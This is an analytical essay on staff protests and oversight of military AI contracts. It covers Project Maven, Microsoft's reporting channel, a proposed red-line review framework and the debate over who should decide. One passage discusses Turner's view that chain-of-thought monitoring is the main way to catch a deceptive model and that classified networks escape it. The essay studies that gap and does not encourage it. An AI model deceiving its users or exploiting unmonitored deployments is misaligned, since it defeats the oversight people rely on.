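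If dissent helped to stop the drone project, it was probably the Maven protest eight years earlier. Google built its system for reviewing AI projects in 2018, alongside the principles it wrote in response to that protest. It kept reviewers after deleting the ban on weapons, so it still employed people whose job was to raise objections. This link is plausible, but no public document shows which rule the reviewers applied or whether they had any protest in mind.

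Anthropic judged that its proposal for the same contest did not cross its written limit on autonomous weapons, and entered, but was not selected. The company that withdrew had deleted its own limit. Later stages of the contest included "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", so a reviewer's answer may have depended on which part of the work they considered.

Google's reviewers could see what the contest was for, but they had no list of uses to examine for the classified deal. The Next Web interprets the two decisions as distinguishing between selling access to general models and building particular weapons. That distinction is a coherent rule for choosing contracts but a poor measure of danger, because a general model might end up doing similar work on a network that Google cannot see.

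### Microsoft's new reporting channel

Microsoft has published more about its procedures. On 5 November 2025, six weeks after the company cut off some of Unit 8200's services, Brad Smith announced a new "Trusted Technology Review" section of Microsoft's internal portal for reporting misconduct, in a message that GeekWire printed. Employees can use it to report, anonymously if they wish, practices that they think violate Microsoft's policies on developing and deploying technology. The company's rule against retaliation applies to these reports.

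Microsoft also put its message to employees before shareholders, filing it with the American securities regulator the same day. Its *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025) states that the message concerned the subject of Proposal 9 at the coming shareholders' meeting, which asked Microsoft to assess how well its human-rights checks prevented customers from misusing its products. The proposal won more than 26% of the vote that December, GeekWire reported, which is a lot for a proposal that management opposes. Staff, investors and the Guardian's reporters were all pressing Microsoft at once, but the form of the concession suggests that Microsoft was responding to staff, because investors had asked for a report and Microsoft created a channel for employees.

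Smith also promised a stronger review before Microsoft signs contracts that need extra human-rights checks. Seven months later, in its June 2026 summary, Microsoft described those changes as "well underway", with a team still working out how to apply the process efficiently. It also promised to:

- review its policies periodically as a project or the political situation changes;
- give employees clearer guidance on when to raise a concern;
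- look again at how it manages security clearances in some countries outside the United States.

An employee with a security clearance from a foreign government may be unable to tell Microsoft headquarters what that government is doing with Azure. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that Microsoft would change how it oversees such employees. The inquiry had also considered whether staff in Israel felt divided loyalties, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026).

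There is little evidence of how well any of this works. Microsoft's June summary does not say how many reports the company received through the channel, or give an example of a contract that changed because of one. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses" in the year to June 2026. These are uses of AI that could, for example, injure people or restrict their rights. Nearly 30% of the cases were custom solutions for customers. The total doesn't show how many reviews involved military uses or how many ended in refusal.

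In one known case, Microsoft employees filed internal ethics reports about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of the company's cloud, according to IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice centre that published a new shareholder proposal in July. Microsoft responded that it did "not believe" the agency was using the cloud for mass surveillance. It isn't clear whether the employees used the new channel.

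IPJC's main criticism is that the Guardian, rather than Microsoft's own checks, discovered the Israeli unit's misuse. The new channel partly answers this. Some employees very likely knew about the segregated area Microsoft had set up for Unit 8200, and if one of them had told headquarters in 2022, the company might have acted three years sooner. But the channel is for breaches of policy, so an engineer who thinks no army should have Azure has no breach to report. Microsoft also still promises not to read its customers' files, so a report based only on suspicion may not lead to any action.

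All these measures concern customers and contracts, not how well Microsoft's AI performs in war, though reporters had raised that question too. According to The Decoder, AP listed mistranslation among the sources of error in Israel's AI-assisted targeting. A stricter review of the customer would not show how often a model mistranslates intercepted phone calls.

### How Turner's framework would work

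Alex Turner's proposal to Google was an attempt to connect the two decisions. He has published the 25-page text as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, in a form that any company selling both AI and cloud services could adopt. It has two red lines:

- The company's AI may not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each attack. A person who approves recommendations too quickly to evaluate them does not count.
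- The company's AI may not turn bulk data into profiles of individuals whom the government has not already identified, on specific evidence, as people to investigate. This covers data that an agency has bought commercially.

The framework exempts defences against incoming missiles, as well as logistics and research that does not involve real targets. It also allows militaries to look for previously unknown people in a war zone, but any attack on them must satisfy the rule on human control.

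Turner tied a customer's permitted uses to the company's ability to monitor them. Work near either red line would have to run on the company's own cloud or on a connected system at the customer's site, where the company could monitor it and switch it off. On an isolated network, the customer would get only models for narrow tasks such as translation or maintenance. Researchers would first try to remove any ability these models had to choose targets or profile people, and each licence would expire after 12 months.

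A review body of seven would check contracts against the red lines. Four members would come from AI research and two from the division that sells to governments, which at Google is part of the cloud business. The other would be an outsider to AI research and engineering, such as an expert in the law of war. The Chief Scientist would appoint them all. A contract would go through these steps:

1. If a contract might cross a red line, the body reviews it before anyone signs. It has ten working days and can take up to ten more. If it raises no objection in that time, the contract can go ahead.
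2. If the body objects, only the Chief Scientist or the chief executive can approve the contract anyway, and they must explain why in writing.
3. If a majority of the body still objects, the company adds the case to a count of overruled findings in a yearly report to its AI staff.
4. If a larger majority objects, the case goes to a committee of the company's board, which does not have to act.

Turner made the body advisory so that management might accept it, and he included the board's role partly so that he could concede it in negotiations. He also argued to management that documenting its reviews would help a company defend itself against a negligence claim. In 2026 an American appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a contractor at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but no court has yet held an AI developer liable in a similar way.

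Under Turner's proposal, anyone working on a military deployment could also ask whether it complied and would get an answer within ten working days. If management had overruled the oversight body, the employee could refuse to continue. DeepMind's union campaign calls for a broader right of refusal and its own form of ethics oversight, but Turner's version has the advantage that employees would find out when there is something to refuse.

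### Where the framework could fail

Management could ignore the body with few immediate consequences. Suppose Google had adopted the framework, published its report every January, and overruled the body on the April 2026 deal. Most of its AI staff would have learned nine months later only that management had overruled one finding, without the body's reasoning or management's explanation. A member who resigned over the decision could tell them sooner without approval, which may be the strongest provision in the document.

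The capped delay would be too long under a Pentagon ultimatum like the one Hegseth gave Anthropic, which allowed three days. Turner describes the cap as ten days, but the extension brings it to four working weeks, and the count starts only when the body confirms that it has all the documents. Facing a three-day deadline, management would have to overrule an unfinished review or risk losing the contract.

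The voting rules also make profiling cases hard to send to the board. Four votes make a majority, so the researchers could object to a contract without support from sales. But sending a case to the board takes five votes if it involves targeting and six if it involves profiling. Only five members come from outside sales, so a profiling case needs at least one vote from a salesperson. Members must also stand aside when their own team negotiated the contract. If both sales members came from that team, only five people could vote, and on a literal reading a profiling case could never reach the board.

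Secrecy is a harder problem. Two or three members would have security clearances and would give the others an unclassified summary of what they had seen. Turner argues that such summaries belong to the company and that the government has no authority to classify them. That is optimistic, because American rules on classified information also cover paraphrases. A cleared engineer who misjudged what could be shared could face prosecution. The framework lets members stay silent if an outside lawyer confirms a credible legal risk, but the body might then learn very little about the most sensitive cases.

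Turner's rules excluded ordinary storage and computing, so they would have covered AI that analysed Palestinian phone calls, but not the storage of the recordings on Azure.

The body would depend heavily on the Chief Scientist, who could also remove its members. Turner had Jeff Dean in mind, and Dean left within five months of their lunch. If the Chief Scientist leaves, the framework passes the role's powers to the body's chair. It can't stop a chief executive from abolishing the body, though the company would have to give staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved objections. Google gave no such warning before it deleted its ban on weapons.

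Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. The April deal put general models on isolated networks, which his rules forbid, so he was in effect asking Google to be willing to give up the deal. Even if the Pentagon had accepted, the limits might have been hard to enforce. According to the legal publication Lawfare, many of these AI deals reportedly use a type of agreement outside the standard federal contracting rules. The outcome of a dispute then depends largely on what the two sides wrote down.

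### Safety frameworks and conventional war

AI developers already have frontier safety frameworks, in which they list model abilities that could cause severe harm, set thresholds for them, and describe the precautions they will take when a model reaches a threshold.

| Framework | Main dangers covered |
|---|---|
| Google, version 3 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that might undermine human control |
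| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by the model; automated research |

None of these versions has a threshold for conventional military uplift, meaning the added ability a model gives its user to fight, choose targets or build ordinary weapons. The cyberattack thresholds cover some military work, but a model could become much better at planning air strikes without reaching any of them.

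Developers wrote these frameworks mainly with criminals, terrorists and uncontrolled models in mind. The usual precautions are to make a model refuse dangerous requests and to prevent its theft, which make little sense when the user is an army the company has chosen to supply. Microsoft's equivalent framework covers abilities that someone could misuse "to threaten national security", but most American executives would not describe helping the Pentagon that way.

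OpenAI's criteria may be another reason. OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other things, the harm would be severe and would not have been possible without advanced AI. Armies could already kill thousands of people, so AI help with conventional warfare might not seem new enough. But OpenAI also considers scale and cost, so a model that let one officer prepare a hundred strikes a day might qualify.

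No published staff demand since 2018 has asked for such a threshold. Employees have asked companies to cancel contracts, ban weapons, refuse classified work, disclose their customers and set up ethics boards. Turner's framework comes closest because it would test the model as well as the contract. Researchers would have to judge whether a model for an isolated network had lost its ability to choose targets.

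Protesters who object to helping an army kill had a good reason not to ask for more testing. If Google found that Gemini identified targets accurately, management could use the better risk assessment to argue for signing the contract. A test threshold would mainly suit employees such as the anonymous DeepMind researcher, who complained that Google had not evaluated its model for this work.

A developer could also drop a threshold, as Google dropped its ban on weapons. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, published by Tech Policy Press, calls Anthropic's current framework "stripped-down". It quotes co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

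"Any lawful use" terms shift more of the responsibility for managing risk to the government, according to the legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”*. The Pentagon strategy that demanded those terms also treated testing and evaluation as possible obstacles, which a new Barrier Removal Board could waive. The Pentagon still tests each new version of Claude, but a developer that relies on those tests has no assurance that the Pentagon will always carry them out.

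### What staff can add, and what limits it

The people who train a model know how it fails. They have seen it invent facts or misread images, and they can often tell when a sales pitch overstates what the model can do. Dario Amodei made this sort of argument when he told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. According to Turner, the Google and OpenAI employees who signed the brief supporting Anthropic were partly vouching, as experts, for the company's technical concerns.

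Turner raised a more specific problem in the essay about his resignation. One of the best ways to catch a model deceiving its users is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Turner expects any credible argument that Gemini is safe to rely heavily on this monitoring. Google's staff can't do it on a classified network, and he doubts that the military will have people trained to do it. He is partly guessing about how the Pentagon's system is set up. But if he is right, Google's safety case does not apply to classified networks, where a deceptive model could do some of the most harm, even if the Pentagon's intentions are good.

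Employees can also warn management early. In March, while senior managers were assuring him that Google would never accept the Pentagon's terms, Turner circulated a memo predicting that it would. He pointed to the company's government business, its antitrust troubles and the vagueness of its revised principles. He was right, but as far as he could tell he persuaded none of the managers. Such a warning is useful only if someone with authority has to respond to it.

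Classified use makes staff knowledge less valuable over time. A researcher may know how often Gemini misreads a chart or an ordinary photograph, but not how it performs on drone footage in bad weather. If it misreads that footage, the error report will probably stay on the military's network. Google's engineers then can't correct the fault or cite it in an objection.

Managers also have some reason to discount protesters' warnings about risk. People who sign a letter against military work have usually already decided that they oppose it, which may make them more easily convinced of technical problems. Employees who wanted to stay in the drone-swarm contest may have been harder to convince for the opposite reason. Neither group's judgment is a good substitute for a test designed before anyone knows the result. Turner's mix of researchers, sales staff and an outsider was a sensible response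 to these biases, although the Chief Scientist could still pick seven people who agreed with each other.

The people best able to run such a test can no longer do so once they leave the company. Turner could publish his criticisms after leaving DeepMind, but he could no longer examine its unreleased models. A former employee's knowledge of Gemini's faults also goes out of date with each new version.

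## Replacement suppliers and the dispute over who should decide

The Pentagon could continue Project Maven with another supplier, and Google announced its exit nine months in advance, which gave the Pentagon time to find one. A successful protest changes which company does the work, but its effect on what an army can do depends on how easily the army can replace the company that left.

### Maven after Google

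Press reports in December 2019 named Palantir, a software company with a long history of intelligence work, as Google's replacement on Maven. Little is publicly known about who did what on the project over the next few years, and several firms probably shared the work. Palantir's role is clear from May 2024, when it won a five-year contract to offer the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

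Most of the later figures come from *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The last entry is from *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

| Date | Size of the programme |
|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Google's share of the first deal is $15 million over 18 months |
| 2018 | More than 60 sites use Maven |
| May 2024 | Palantir wins its five-year contract |
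| 2025 | The Pentagon raises the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 people use the system |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 people use it |
| October 2026 | The Marine Corps opens it to all its commands |

Google's engineers had worked on recognising objects in drone video. Palantir's system combines many kinds of intelligence and greatly speeds up the choice of targets. It is close to the clickable battlefield map that Maven's founder, Drew Cukor, had wanted. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the system has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) adds that the Pentagon now uses it for logistics, readiness and budgeting.

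Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. The figure measures speed, not accuracy, and doesn't show how many of those strikes would have happened without Maven. Stanley also has an interest in promoting the programme, whose results he called "magic on the battlefield". But the growth in users and spending still shows that the 2018 protest did not stop Maven.

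### Delay, price and quality

The protest might still have made Maven slower to develop, more expensive or less accurate than it would have been with Google. Any delay was probably short, because Google kept working until March 2019 and the Pentagon kept the software afterwards. The price may have gone up, since Google had accepted a small contract partly in the hope of winning JEDI, and a replacement without that hope had less reason to keep its price low. Google also had some of the world's best image-recognition researchers, so the first replacement's software may have been less accurate. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that would settle these questions.

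The Pentagon's attempt to do without Anthropic provides better evidence, although in that case the government expelled the supplier and staff protest played no known part. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear in October 2026 whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude. They say the military was relying more on OpenAI but struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, though the reports they link to about those struggles date from March.

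In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month the contractors learned they could disregard the order for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials at the National Security Agency had argued that finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model.

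Staff at a company with a clearly superior model could do more to limit a military capability than the Maven protesters could, at least until a rival caught up. In 2018, several companies could build software to find objects in video, and Google said the software it supplied was open-source.

The Pentagon is trying to depend less on any one company. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, as reported in Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). In April 2026 its AI chief said that relying too much on one provider is "never a good thing", according to AI Law Wiki (2026). If four models are already installed and the Pentagon loses one, it only has to switch to the next best and accept any difference in quality.

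Officials also want secure data centres that the government owns and contractors operate, because the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial ones. Harper reports that they have asked Congress to fund these under the name "AI Arsenal". The data centres would give the Pentagon some protection if a cloud company decided to stop working with it, though it would still need contractors' engineers to run them.

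Other suppliers are usually willing to step in. For the doctoral thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI companies and interviewed some of them. Bowne found that the industry saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer and the Pentagon's contracting rules as among the biggest obstacles. The thesis covers the people who run companies, not the engineers who might object, and Bowne is a military lawyer with an interest in better procurement. Even so, it suggests that contracting rules kept more AI companies out of defence in those years than ethical objections did.

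Fortune (2024) describes how Silicon Valley's established internet companies avoided military work while trying to recruit and keep left-leaning engineers, whereas Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril built their businesses on it. People who join Palantir know who its customers are, so a successful protest at Google tends to move military work to companies where another protest is less likely.

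### The Pentagon's doubts about Google

Google's withdrawal from Maven did have one lasting effect at the Pentagon, where some officials stopped trusting the company. The New York Times reported their fears on 18 March 2026 in *Google Sits Pretty as A.I. Rivals Compete for Pentagon Favor*, citing two people familiar with the discussions and a former official. The former official said the brief supporting Anthropic had reminded decision-makers of the 2018 protests, and that some in the administration worried Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again.

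If these accounts are right, the Maven protest was still affecting Google's defence business eight years later, though the effect seems to have been small. Eight days before the Times article, the Pentagon had announced that it was giving Google's AI agents to its workforce of three million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026) reported that Google was quietly gaining Pentagon work while its two rivals argued in public. Google signed the classified deal less than six weeks after the Times article, so the doubts may have delayed the deal but did not prevent it.

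A buyer who thinks a supplier might leave should count the expected cost of replacing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing Gemini on classified networks would cost the Pentagon $300 million, and that officials think Google is 10 percentage points more likely than a rival to pull out. Google's offer would then have to be worth $30 million more than the rival's to be equally attractive. That is a serious handicap on a contract worth $200 million, and Google would face it even if its current employees were content.

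The buyer can also demand terms that make it harder for the supplier to give in to its staff, as Israel seems to have done with Project Nimbus. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), the contract bars Google and Amazon from halting services because of boycott pressure or denying them to particular government bodies. Israel awarded the contract three years after Maven, but whether its negotiators had Google's employees in mind is unknown.

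The Pentagon may have had similar reasons in April 2026. Google could let its classified contract lapse, as it did with Maven, but while the contract runs, the clause on safety filters prevents Google from quietly tightening them to placate its staff. The Pentagon's strong bargaining position could explain that clause on its own. Distrust of Google after the 2018 Maven protest is a plausible additional reason, and if it contributed, the protest made the 2026 contract harder for later employees to influence.

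Such a reputation also fades. The longer Google keeps the classified contract despite letters and resignations, the less reason Pentagon officials have to fear that protests will lead it to give up the work, as it did with Project Maven.

### How the Google protests compare with others

Pi and colleagues studied 43 cases in which people affected by AI, or groups acting for them, made specific demands of those responsible for it. They found 87 candidates in a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic studies and the news. They kept those in which identifiable people had taken concrete action against an identifiable company or authority, and stopped adding cases when further ones revealed nothing new. One researcher coded every case, two others each checked half, and the three resolved disagreements over 12 cases together.

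They sorted the outcomes into four levels:

- relief for individuals, such as compensation;
- repair or abandonment of the AI system;
- wider changes to policy or services;
- little or no change.

They coded 16 of the 43 cases as leading to abandonment. A case can have outcomes at several levels, and Maven is one of only five that combined abandonment with a wider change, in its case the AI Principles. They list Nimbus as "ongoing" after more than five years.

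Contests tended to succeed when the harm was easy to trace to someone and the institution had an easy alternative. Britain withdrew an algorithm for grading school-leavers within days in 2020 because it could use teachers' assessments instead. The study also finds that one advantage can't make up for the lack of another, so a large coalition may still fail if nobody can enforce its demands. Pi and colleagues attribute the failure of the Nimbus protests to the binding contract and Google's business interests, and add that the harms were still only anticipated. But the Maven petitioners were also objecting mostly to what the software might do later, so the contract better explains the different outcomes.

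Alternative suppliers can make a protest against a military contract easier to win but less consequential. Google could give up Maven easily partly because the Pentagon had other suppliers, so leaving did not deprive soldiers of a system they used. But those suppliers also limited what Google's departure achieved.

The study's coding hides this. The study defines abandonment as suspending, discontinuing or removing the system or the contested feature, but in Maven's case only Google's participation ended. It also treats the case as resolved within 2018, and its summary ends with the AI Principles and doesn't mention that Google deleted the ban on weapons in 2025. Pi and colleagues warn that victories are often partial or reversible and that abandoned systems can return elsewhere, but they don't cite Maven, which fits that warning well.

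Their comparison with Hollywood is more encouraging for DeepMind's union. American screenwriters began a strike in May 2023 and ended it that September with a contract that included protections against AI. Unlike Google's principles, a contract binds the employer. But the writers bargained over their own work, whereas DeepMind's staff also want to restrict their employer's customers.

The sample can't show how often employee protests succeed. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, which they acknowledge favour high-profile disputes. If a manager quietly drops a contract after three engineers object, that success never becomes news, and neither does the failure of a petition with 20 signatures. The bias could make protest look more or less effective than it is. The only two military cases in the sample, Maven and Nimbus, are both at Google. The sample omits Microsoft's HoloLens letter,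 which failed, and the campaign over Unit 8200.

### The case for leaving defence to governments

Toh and Mullins quote Emil Michael as saying that one lesson of the dispute with Anthropic was that the American military's rules and policies can't be left to a single company. Satya Nadella used a similar argument in 2019 to defend the HoloLens contract against Microsoft employees. Voters can remove a government whose defence policy they dislike, but not Google's engineers, who are also richer and more concentrated in a few cities than the people they would be deciding for.

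But a government can set defence policy without having a right to any particular company's labour. Google did not overrule the Pentagon by leaving Maven, since the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers. Refusal constrains policy only when nobody else can do the work, or when every capable company refuses together, as the joint letter of February 2026 proposed. The democratic objection is therefore strongest against the protests that would be most effective. Critics can't consistently claim both that a withdrawal is pointless because a rival will step in and that it takes defence policy away from elected leaders.

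Congress can require companies by law to supply the US military, so even an indispensable company would not have the final decision. Hegseth threatened to use one such law, the Defense Production Act, against Anthropic. When the government compels a company, it at least acts publicly and courts can review what it did, whereas a company that signs a contract voluntarily may never have to explain its decision.

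The argument also depends on whose government is buying. An American engineer at Google has some reason to defer to officials whom American voters can remove. A British researcher in DeepMind's London office cannot vote in American elections, and most of the people who protested against Nimbus cannot vote in Israeli ones.

Others worry more about the consequences of protests than about who has the authority to decide. When Google dropped out of the JEDI bidding in 2018, GZERO Media saw it as part of a pattern that might give China an edge in its technological competition with the United States. Demis Hassabis now argues that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them. Maven grew enormously without Google, which gives this argument little support. The trouble over replacing Claude gives it more, because losing a leading model evidently worried the officials who secure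 the Pentagon's systems. If a protest removed the best supplier during a war, soldiers who depended on it could die.

Withdrawal may also leave the work to a less careful company. That is a good reason for a careful company to stay if it can influence how the customer uses its product, but Google gave up most of that influence in April 2026. Google could still help by supplying a model that makes fewer mistakes, even if it can't monitor the network. But it is not publicly known whether Gemini is more reliable than its rivals at military tasks, so Google's managers can't assume that their participation makes war safer.

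### The case for staff refusal

The Maven petitioners wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" (quoted in Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). For people who hold this view, the fact that Palantir will do the work instead doesn't answer the objection, because in refusing to help kill they are making a claim about their own conduct.

Critics can reply that conscience justifies only personal refusal. An engineer may decline to work on a targeting system but isn't entitled to stop colleagues who want to build it. Some of those colleagues were disappointed when Google left the drone-swarm contest. This argument works well for a separate project like Maven, but less well for a general model like Gemini, whose developers can't opt out of the military part of their work. Employees in that position have a fair claim to be heard, but not to decide for everyone.

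The argument that law lags behind AI was already being made in 2018, when the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that weapons without direct human control were "threatening to outpace international deliberations". Castelino reports that 26 countries then supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, while five, including the United States, Britain and Israel, rejected negotiations on new international law. Campaigners used Google's pledge to press for a treaty and for similar promises from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, so the Maven protest had some influence beyond Google, even if it didn't slow the programme.

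American law still lacked adequate safeguards on military AI when Google signed its classified deal. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that some outside groups hoped to add safeguards to the annual defence policy bill. The anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said of mass surveillance that "we just don't have the laws or the regulations".

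A gap in the law doesn't by itself make employees the right people to fill it. They could lobby Congress like anyone else, and a rule that Google's staff imposed on its customers would bind people who had no say in it. The best reply to this objection is that refusing a contract is easier to reverse than letting the military use the technology. Google could turn down a contract this year and sign it next year, once Congress had set limits. Together with the researcher's worry about precedent, this supports waiting, which is what one organiser of the April letter was asking for. It doesn't support a permanent ban on military customers, and waiting has a disadvantage if an adversary does not wait.

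Secrecy weakens the claim that voters are in control. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. Citizens can hardly judge a contract they can't read, and it was employees who told the public about Maven and about Google's talks with the Pentagon in 2026.

Armed forces need some secrets, and an engineer who leaks a document may not know what it would reveal to an enemy. But Google could publish the clauses on permitted Pentagon uses of Gemini without disclosing any operation, just as OpenAI published part of its agreement. Employees who ask for this have a stronger democratic case than those who ask for a veto, because the information would let voters and Congress decide.
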